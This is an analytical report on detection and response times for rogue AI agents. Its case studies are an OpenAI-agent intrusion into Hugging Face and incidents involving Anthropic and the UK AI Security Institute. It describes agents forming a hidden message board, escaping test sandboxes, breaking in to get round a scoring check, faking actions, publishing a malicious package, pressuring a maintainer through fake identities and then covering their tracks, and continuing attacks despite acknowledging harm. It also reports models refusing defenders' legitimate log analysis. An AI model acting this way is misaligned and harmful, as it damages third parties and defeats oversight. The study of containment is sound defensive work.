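Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry, thinks people greatly overestimate AI attacks. He argues in *Machine Speed is a lie* that language models are among the slowest kinds of automation, and that WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time ChatGPT takes to answer "hello". He thinks most criminals have no reason to switch to AI, because simpler tools are cheaper and already work.

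That is a good argument about criminals, who can choose between tools. But a rogue agent needs a model to act at all, so it must either spread slowly or not spread. An agent that spreads more slowly than WannaCry may still spread too fast to stop.

Hutchins's evidence on defences is more useful. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The network was deliberately vulnerable, with no security software or defenders. But the success rate was still rising when the attempts reached their spending limit, and stronger models have followed. The institute published no timings, and Hutchins found no reliable comparison of how quickly AI and human attackers move through a network.

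The security company CrowdStrike found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold in an organisation to a second machine or to more powerful access. The fastest took 27 seconds. Hutchins stresses that an organisation has to decide how to contain the attack, and then contain it, within that time. In many organisations this takes days, because the security team that sees the alert has to ask other departments before it can disconnect anything.

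So an organisation under attack may have less than half an hour to protect its network, whether or not the attacker is an AI. If it takes longer, an AI agent will control more of that organisation's machines, but it may still be far from entrenched across the internet.

Hutchins recommends letting security software disconnect a machine and lock its accounts as soon as it detects certain kinds of activity. Most such products can already do this. A false alarm interrupts an employee's work, but staff can reconnect the machine afterwards. Moore and colleagues also favoured automatic defences in 2003, when the threat was a few hundred bytes of code.

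### Minutes, hours or days

Only small, fixed programs have spread across the internet in minutes. Writing and releasing such a worm is the most plausible way for a rogue agent to make itself much harder to remove in that time. The worm could open up thousands of machines for the agent to use later. It wouldn't contain the agent's model and couldn't change what it was programmed to do, and few of the machines would have chips that could run the model. But responders who arrived an hour later would have thousands of machines to check for the agent.

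Agents that call a company's model would be slower than worms, because the model has to work out how to get into each machine. They could still move from one easy target to the next in well under an hour. The company can cut them off centrally, so the response window depends mostly on how soon it notices them.

Agents that carry a small open model could multiply within hours if there were enough vulnerable machines with the right chips. The warnings about very short response windows fit these agents best, because no company can switch them off. An agent that carried the weights of a leading model would probably need days to establish more than a few copies. Copying the weights could take as little as an hour, but the agent would also have to find a suitable group of servers for each copy.

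All the measured rates for AI agents come from undefended targets. In the July 2026 intrusion, OpenAI's agents got into a real company, but they did not try to copy themselves there, so the incident gives no rate of spread. Nobody has published how often a self-copying agent succeeds against networks whose owners install patches, watch for intruders and disconnect infected machines.

Agents multiply only if each copy makes more than one new copy, on average, before someone removes it. With one attempt an hour, a copy has to survive for about three hours to replace itself if its success rate is 33 per cent, and about 17 hours if it is 6 per cent. Defenders who usually found copies sooner would shrink the population. If they took the typical ten days, the agents would keep growing in number for as long as they could find machines, even with a success rate below 1 per cent.

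## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Hugging Face's security software produced warnings while OpenAI's agents were moving through the company's systems in July 2026, but the agents still went from running commands on one machine to controlling several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time by ending the tests they were running in, but its staff did not connect them with the break-in until 20 July.

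The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of rogue agents. Hugging Face published a short notice on 16 July and a detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own study of what the agents did and why, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

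### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in closed environments that are supposed to keep them off the internet. Agents there could still fetch software packages from an internal store, which ran a program called Artifactory. Many agents used the same password for the store, so they could read what others had written there.

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the store on 20 April. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own, and the store became a message board. The agents were using a password that OpenAI had given them, so this took no hacking. By 26 May some had also used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time an OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and going online against the rules, but OpenAI does not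 describe any response.

The agents often did this because they could not finish their tasks in the intended way. One had to complete a spreadsheet from online documents that it couldn't open. Training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round such obstacles. The attack was led by an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. OpenAI later found that agents had probed forbidden systems more and more often during one of the model's training runs.

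On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over the store. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

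The detection lag arguably ended on 27 June, because people who could have ended the run knew much of what the agents were doing. On that view, OpenAI then kept to a wrong decision for three weeks. But if detection means recognising that agents are acting without authorisation and that someone must respond, it came on 19 July at the earliest. The sensor worked on 27 June, so better sensors alone would not have helped then.

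The agents kept using the store so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day staff found an unauthorised administrator account, opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and took the store offline. A rebuilt store was running five and a half hours later, without the old messages or the shared password. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

OpenAI had repaired the store but had not changed the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were coordinating. The research model had also been trained while the earlier message board existed. At 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were on the internet again through a different flaw, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

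### From the test environment into Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 problems, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board by 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

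Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted, which implies an average doubling time of about 31 minutes. Growth then slowed, and three hours later the number had reached only 76. The agents that joined were already running on computing power supplied by OpenAI, so none of this growth was self-replication. It shows that a rogue group can grow within hours without its agents copying themselves, if a developer is running many similar agents that can find one another.

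The agents first took over a machine rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, and used it as a base outside OpenAI. On 10 July they found 14 working Hugging Face passwords in a public dataset. Early the next morning, one of Hugging Face's production machines leaked credentials while processing a malicious dataset that an agent had uploaded. The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face production machine at 16:07.

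After that, the agents advanced quickly. They gained full control of one machine at 19:53 and administrator control of several clusters at 22:43, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's own account by the IT firm noze. The second step depended on an ordinary mistake by Hugging Face, which had given a shared account far more power than it needed. OpenAI's figure of under 13 hours covers the time until the agents had also shown that they could control the underlying machines in more than one cluster.

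| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First note on the message board, 12 May | Alert that started OpenAI's response, 19 July | 68 days |
| Alert after which the run continued, 27 June | Alert that started OpenAI's response, 19 July | 22 days |
| Internet access, 8 July | Alert that started OpenAI's response, 19 July | 11.5 days |
| First commands at Hugging Face, 11 July | Full control of one machine | 3 hours 46 minutes |
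| First commands at Hugging Face, 11 July | Administrator control of several clusters | 6 hours 36 minutes |
| First commands at Hugging Face, 11 July | Last recorded action, 13 July | 46 hours |
| Alert that started OpenAI's response, 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Alert that started OpenAI's response, 19 July | Last running version of the model family shut down, 29 July | 10 days |

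These times were measured, but the records sometimes disagree. According to noze, Hugging Face found the agents running commands on the rented machine at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI gives 08:30. That difference of about four and a half hours matters little over eleven days, but it matters a lot when the response window is only hours long.

The agents did less damage than their access allowed. The only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to a Hugging Face summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). They also downloaded some of the company's private source code. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the attack, told Fortune (2026) that whenever an agent called a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result. Hugging Face recovered records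 of roughly 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

Much of the attack also ended for reasons unrelated to the defenders. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect an outside process killed them. The remaining agents went on collecting passwords and source code for another day and a half. Nobody knows how far the full group would have got in that time.

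### What Hugging Face detected and did

It is unclear when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, so detection would have come on 11 July, the day the agents got in. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Hugging Face therefore took between a few hours and a little over two days to detect the intrusion, much less than the ten days that organisations typically take.

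An AI system that sorts security warnings raised the alarm by connecting several of them. According to noze, multiple security tools had reacted to the intruders, but Hugging Face failed to raise the priority of the warnings and combine them during the attack. The agents did most of their work over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious warning reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

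Once Hugging Face knew about the intrusion, it cut off the agents' network access, closed the two ways in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also had Modal lock the agents out of the rented machine. It did all this without knowing whose agents they were. On 16 July it still could not say which model was behind the attack, or whether that model was running on a company's servers or the attacker's own.

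Blocking suspicious addresses alone would have done little, because the agents sent commands and collected results through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face's own site. Hugging Face could block the agents' access to its own systems but could not reach the source of the attack. If the agents had kept looking for new ways in, Hugging Face would have had to keep removing them until OpenAI acted.

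Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. It first gave its logs to leading commercial models, which refused to analyse them because the commands looked like an attack. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the work. A defender with only hours to act could lose much of that time to refusals, so the company advises others to have a suitable model ready beforehand.

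### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public notice. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data, Fortune reports. At that point, nobody at OpenAI suspected the company's own agents.

OpenAI's response started with an alert at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and a monitoring tool detected unusual requests involving accounts and passwords. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

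The agents gained a lot of access in those five and a half hours. By 14:43 they had used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including some belonging to the security monitoring tool. Just before 16:00 they took full control of a machine that ran part of the package store, then moved further into the system. OpenAI does not report that they tried to disable the monitoring, though an agent that wanted to stay hidden might well have tried.

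Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that, on the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. The files the earlier agents left in shared storage were enough for different agents to continue their work, so ending a run did not undo what the agents had gained.

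In the early hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and closed 311 areas of the package store that agents had used for messages. Later that day they discovered, almost by accident, who had attacked Hugging Face. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced some of them after being broken into, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same agents.

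Attribution took a week from the end of the attack, and then a day once OpenAI had looked at its own systems. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, though it is not clear when anyone there understood what the name meant. Either company might have identified the source of the attack sooner if they had shared their findings on 17 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about its data.

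Full shutdown took longer than the first containment. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July staff found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. This version was inside OpenAI and was not an escaped copy, but the company had needed ten days to find every running version of the family on its own machines. OpenAI is now building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once.

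### What the outside investigators could check

The independent study describes the agents in detail but does not cover how quickly OpenAI responded. OpenAI limited the study to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excludes the events in May, the alert of 19 July and everything OpenAI did afterwards. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the five and a half hours, the ten days and most of the warnings before July.

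They had good access within those limits. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and took no payment except credits for using its models. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate cover slightly more than 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. The first sets had covered only about 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. Even with the company's cooperation, finding out what had happened took much longer than stopping it.

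OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published study. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model themselves. The records were so long that AI agents had to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The researchers caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. The attacking agents had faked actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although all the fakes the researchers found were small tests.

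Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were trying to find out how the test was scored, although Hugging Face believed they had come to steal the answers. The agents had worked out the codes that would prove success, but they expected an automated judge to check whether they had earned them properly. They broke into Hugging Face to get round that check. OpenAI had no such judge, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

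No agent warned a person, which is also unsettling. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few declined to take part or held back from riskier steps. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six real cases of an agent considering whether to alert humans.

### How much earlier the alarm could have come

OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, on 10 July or earlier. That is at least nine days before the alert of 19 July. By 10 July the agents would already have been on the internet for about two days, but an alarm then might have prevented the breach of Hugging Face.

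The new monitoring of the models' written reasoning would probably have caught these agents easily, because they wrote openly about cheating. It would work less well on agents that kept their plans out of their reasoning. OpenAI also tested the safeguards from its customer products. One has a second model review risky actions, and in early experiments it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it checked. OpenAI had left these product safeguards off because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without restrictions. It already monitored written reasoning in some places, but mostly where staff used models for internal coding, not in research tests.

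An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's new half-hour limit for ruling out a false alarm addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than the monitoring does. The alert that day was real and staff knew which test had caused it, so the new rule would have required them to stop.

The rule would probably have helped on 19 July too. If staff had paused the runs within an hour of the alert, the agents would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before they read the 956 secrets.

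### What governments did

Governments played no part in stopping the agents, as far as the companies' accounts show. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and had told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI does not mention any government order behind its own shutdown. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the first political reaction came on 23 July, when two members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act and named the incident as an example. The Senate hearing on rogue AI took place later, by September.

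Schneier, a security expert, asked on 3 August why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the main US law against computer hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that got out of a laboratory. A reader replied that intent would be hard to prove and that the incident looked more like recklessness. Prosecution would punish a developer only afterwards, so it could not stop agents that were still active.

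Schneier also pointed out that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. For a week after the attack ended, nobody knew that the model wasn't Chinese. The players in RAND's exercise feared this kind of uncertainty, in which they would have to decide whether a hostile state or a rogue AI was responsible before they had the evidence. Hugging Face's measures in July worked regardless of who was responsible, so no official had to guess.

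### The case for hours and the case for days

The agents' progress on 11 July is the best real evidence that a response may have to come within hours. They ran their first commands at Hugging Face just after noon Washington time, on a Saturday, and controlled several clusters by about 6:45 that evening. A committee of senior officials would have struggled even to meet in that time, and would not have known whose agents they were. The events of 19 July also support this, because the agents took over more of OpenAI's research systems while responders were still investigating.

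The agents controlled Hugging Face's clusters but were not entrenched. Hugging Face removed them by 13 July, and OpenAI could end the runs at any time. Because the agents gained access quickly, there was more to repair afterwards, but they could still be stopped after that weekend.

Most of the time passed before OpenAI's staff recognised the problem. The first steps to stop the runs came on 19 July, 281 hours after the agents returned to the internet on 8 July. For 276 of those hours, or 98 per cent, staff had no alert that they acted on. If they had taken a full day to respond to the last alert instead of five and a half hours, the total would have grown by less than 7 per cent. An effective response to the alert of 27 June would have prevented the attack.

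Delay made the agents harder to remove. On 27 June, stopping one run and repairing the package store might have been enough. By late July, OpenAI was rebuilding a cluster, its database and its storage, cutting its research machines off from outside networks, and shutting down a whole family of models. Judging by the work needed to remove them, the agents had become partly entrenched in OpenAI's own systems. This took weeks, and OpenAI never lost the ability to remove them.

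The incident is therefore a good argument for letting company staff, or software, stop a run within minutes of a serious alert. It is a much weaker argument that a government must be ready to act within hours, because the people who contained the agents already controlled the machines and did not need anyone's permission.

### Agents that were not trying to survive

All of these times come from agents that were trying to pass a test. Some agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results might help others on the board. When Hugging Face cancelled their credentials, some of the remaining agents assumed the service was busy and waited for it to recover. The agents had put a lot of effort into deceiving automated checks but hardly any into hiding from people. Even so, OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice them after they got online. An agent trying to keep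 running would presumably have hidden better and prepared for being cut off.

An agent would also have needed a copy of its own weights to survive a shutdown by OpenAI. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues describe any agent copying model weights or trying to, but they also don't say that investigators looked for such copying and ruled it out. OpenAI has since moved the research model's weights to restricted storage and promised tighter control of access to all weights, which would be a sensible precaution whether or not anyone had tried to take them.

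The agents moved far less data than copying a model's weights would have required. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte set of test material. Greenblatt guesses that a leading model's weights take up five terabytes, nearly 7,000 times as much. But even at 100 megabits per second, agents that could reach a file of that size and had an open route out from 8 July could have finished copying it almost a week before the alert of 19 July.

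## Incidents discovered days to months later: Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. By the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a search through 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations.

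The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had set up the environments. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached a database of customer records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 other targets when it couldn't reach its own, and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

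The search had missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

### How long each incident went unnoticed

Anthropic hasn't dated every run. It says the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April. Casar (2026), a US congressman who wrote to the company's chief executive, puts the research model's incident in June. The Opus 4.7 attack was probably in April, because Opus 4.7 was the oldest of the three models. The date of the Mythos 5 run is unknown, but Anthropic released that model on 9 June, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). If the run was a test before release, at least 45 days passed before anyone noticed.

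| Agent | First unauthorised act | Recognised | Detection lag | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early Claude Opus 4.6** | January | August | 6 to 8 months | September |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Probably April | 24 July | 85 to 114 days | 30 July |
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Unknown, probably before 9 June | 24 July | Probably at least 45 days | 30 July |
| **Internal research model** | June | 24 July | 24 to 53 days | 30 July |
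| **Agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute** | 25 July | 28 July | 2 to 3½ days | 4 August |

Each Claude run in the Anthropic incidents involved only about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the agents had stopped long before anyone at the company knew what they had done. The evidence was in the transcripts, and staff found three of the four cases within a day of starting to look. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests had been run. In a company-wide effort to improve security that spring, Anthropic had overlooked tests run by outside partners.

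The victims didn't raise the alarm either. Anthropic told the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. Casar saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. The company's account gives little reason to disagree, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search.

### The package that was online for an hour

Mythos 5 had read that employees of its fictional target would install a particular Python package, and that the package's name was still unregistered. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to find money for a phone number, but eventually found a free email provider that PyPI accepted.

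The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which Claude used to get into that company's live database.

The agent never became entrenched, so in principle the response window was still open. But a response window measures only how long people have to remove an agent. Once the package was public, they had at most an hour to prevent harm.

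Someone watching the run would have had more time to stop the agent before it published the package. According to Anthropic, the agent took 1,881 actions. It had settled on its plan by the 69th and published the package at around the 1,400th. If the actions were evenly spaced and the run took between 10 and 34 hours, the agent spent between 7 and 24 hours trying to get the package online.

Anthropic has since introduced a monitor that can block an action before the agent carries it out, end the test and alert a person. In the company's tests, such monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Another set of monitors, which read transcripts afterwards, would have missed Mythos 5's attack because the agent's written reasoning led them to treat the target as a simulation.

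### The UK AI Security Institute's alert

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* of 4 August covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It had not told the agents to leave outside systems and people alone.

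In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most came from one Mythos 5 agent, which tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code.

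This activity began on Saturday 25 July. On the morning of Tuesday 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff began reviewing its activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

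That hour is one of the best measurements of how quickly people can stop a rogue agent on machines they control. But the detection was partly luck, because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself. An agent that had not needed Tor might have continued for longer.

Ending the runs did not remove everything the agents had left behind. One agent had posted messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The institute needed GitHub's help to clean up what remained and warn the users the agent had contacted.

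### What a one-hour shutdown order could have changed

A government able to order any AI system off within an hour would have had no reason to use that power in the Anthropic cases while the agents were running, because nobody knew about the incidents. By the time anyone did, the agents were no longer running. Anthropic had also stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July without an order.

Earlier detection could have helped much more. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* emphasises that the same partner had built all four tests. If Anthropic had discovered the January break-in within a week, it could have checked the partner's other environments for open internet connections months before the later incidents. Even if it had taken another week to decide what to do, it would probably have acted in time.

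The victims would have benefited too. An organisation that doesn't know an agent has stolen its passwords has no reason to change them, and it wouldn't learn of the theft from a shutdown order.

### IST's warning levels

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had published a scale in February for judging how serious such incidents are. It is based on seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An incident's level depends on where the signs appear and how they combine.

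| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| **0** | Normal operation, with no warning signs |
| **1** | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| **2** | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign |
| **3** | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two or more signs in one system |
| **4** | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
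| **5** | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective, harm on a large scale |

In August the Institute for Security and Technology placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at Level 2. In all the cases, the agents had moved from test environments to real systems and acquired resources without authorisation.

The scale's wording could support a higher level. IST found three signs in the UK case (resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), which meets one of the criteria for Level 4, but the scale is unclear on whether one criterion is enough. Level 2 is defensible for a handful of incidents during tests, especially as the UK institute found no resulting harm in its case.

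IST warns that at the most serious levels the time between detection and intervention may be too short for containment. But the levels can reflect only the incidents people know about. When IST published the levels, the early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into real systems, and nobody found out for another six months.

### Detecting loss of control from public signals

If companies are slow to find their own incidents, outsiders might find some of them first. *Signals in the Noise*, which draws on 14 interviews with specialists, lists 12 kinds of trace that an agent outside human control might leave. It gives priority to three ways of looking for them:

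- collecting conversations that users have shared publicly and checking them for deception or scheming
- using internet address records and similar data to spot unexpected connections or copies of an agent
- comparing what an agent tells its operators with what it actually does.

The interviewees had most confidence in monitoring traffic to large cloud providers, a method that goes beyond public data. Advanced agents usually have to send their requests to a model run by one of a few such providers, so unusual traffic could reveal an agent. The providers can see this traffic much better than outsiders can.

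According to the paper, public information can't reveal loss of control in real time or with high confidence, and much of the best evidence is in companies' private records. Agents that run entirely on local machines leave fewer outside traces. Nobody had tested the methods on a real incident when the paper appeared in June, because none had been confirmed.

The summer's incidents provide a rough test. The malicious package and the proposed code were public, and outsiders dealt with both quickly. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, and the maintainer refused the code. Neither had to establish that an AI was responsible. But human criminals also routinely use malicious packages and fake accounts, so these signals alone would hardly have led anyone to Anthropic or the institute. Traffic to the model would have helped little, because these agents were running in authorised tests.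 Public signals might therefore help people block an attack long before they help anyone find the agent behind it.

### Were these agents rogue?

Some people object to counting these incidents as cases of rogue agents. The companies and the institute had told the models to attack something, and the models in Anthropic's tests had also been told, wrongly, that everything they could reach was simulated. In July Anthropic said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The Next Web likewise sees a problem with how companies buy and run tests. Despite its title, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) calls the conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way that nobody wanted.

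The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but it explains less well what Claude did there. Anthropic revised its view in September and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the agent's actions one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly reached that judgement for only about 1 per cent.

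*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion about the UK incident. The researchers reran the attack with simulated tools and gave Mythos 5 up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. When they asked, the model usually agreed that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also often attacked after acknowledging the harm. The models may behave differently in a simulation than they would in a real incident.

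In Anthropic's experiments, reminding Mythos 5 of the permitted targets stopped it in 90 per cent of cases if the reminder came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier. Telling an agent to stop may therefore be an unreliable way to contain it, whereas cutting off its access doesn't depend on its cooperation.

The objection is stronger against using these incidents to predict a takeover. None of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents tried to copy itself elsewhere or deliberately escape, and each stuck to the exercise it was given. The delays show how long unauthorised activity can go unrecognised, whatever the cause, but not that an agent could have entrenched itself in that time. A misconfiguration may lengthen the delay, because people have little reason to look for internet attacks from a test they believe is offline.

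Excluding ordinary mistakes would exclude most of the incidents known to have caused harm. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reported incidents in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) and found that 62 of the 72 with real-world harm involved no attacker. The agents were doing their tasks and missed a hazard, such as a test database that was also the live database.

Wang and colleagues' collection runs to October 2026 and includes a case from September, when the Australian government opened an investigation after an OpenAI agent accessed government health portals. In a reconstruction, agents based on five current models used a saved login to enter the restricted area in 14 of 15 runs. Wang and colleagues don't say when the real agent first got in or when anyone noticed, so the case can't yet be used to measure detection lag.

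## What cloud providers can stop, and how quickly

The agents in the 2026 incidents ran on machines that their developers or testers could switch off. If an agent has copied its weights to machines it rents, the cloud provider can probably respond fastest, since it can switch off its own machines without a court order or any knowledge of what is running on them.

Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would need in order to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies. Cloud providers control many of the data centres and the connections into them, so they can act on two of the five at once.

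### What a provider's contract allows

The customer agreement of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets the company suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice". To do so, AWS must reasonably determine that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone, could harm other customers, could make AWS liable or could be fraudulent. A rogue agent that attacked other systems from rented machines would easily meet that test. The table lists five steps a provider could take. The times are estimates of how long each step takes once staff have decided to take it, except where the table gives a contract term or a recorded case.

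| Step | Usual trigger | What the AWS contract says | Time to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspend an account** | Complaint of an attack, suspected fraud, unpaid bill | Allowed at once, with notice to the customer | Minutes |
| **Cut a machine's network access** | Complaint about one address | Covered by the right to suspend part of a service | Minutes (a host acted in under six in a 2020 case) |
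| **Revoke access keys** | Signs that someone has stolen them | Covered by the right to suspend a user's access | Seconds to minutes |
| **Preserve evidence** | Investigation or legal order | AWS may use customers' content only to run the service or comply with the law | Minutes to hours, depending on size |
| **Refuse a customer** | Failed check at sign-up | An account needs a valid email address and means of payment | At once for a new customer, 30 days' notice to drop an existing one without cause |

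The order of these steps matters. Revoking the keys stops an agent from renting more machines, but the ones it already has keep running. Cutting their network access contains the agent and preserves its files and working memory for investigators. Switching the machines off first would erase the memory. Closing the account puts the files at risk too, because AWS normally promises not to delete a former customer's files for 30 days but makes no such promise when it ends the contract for cause.

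AWS's service terms also include a slower procedure, which gives customers two business days to remove content that breaks the law or the contract before AWS removes it. If AWS treated an agent's attack software as unlawful content and sent the notice on a Friday evening, the agent could keep the software until Tuesday. Staff could instead suspend the account that evening if they treated it as a security risk.

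AWS has to notify the customer, which in this case is the agent. The notice comes too late for the agent to save the suspended machines, but an agent with machines elsewhere would learn that someone was looking for it.

Companies that run their own agents can buy tools to do some of this themselves. Axios describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. The product would not stop an agent that had opened accounts in another name.

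None of these powers has a deadline. The contract allows AWS to act immediately but doesn't require it to act, so most of the response time is the time staff take to notice a complaint and believe it.

### The TrickBot takedown

Botnets give a better idea of how long this takes in practice. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control through servers, many of them rented. Criminals used TrickBot, a botnet of more than a million computers, to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware, according to *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020). Microsoft wanted to disrupt it before the November 2020 US election.

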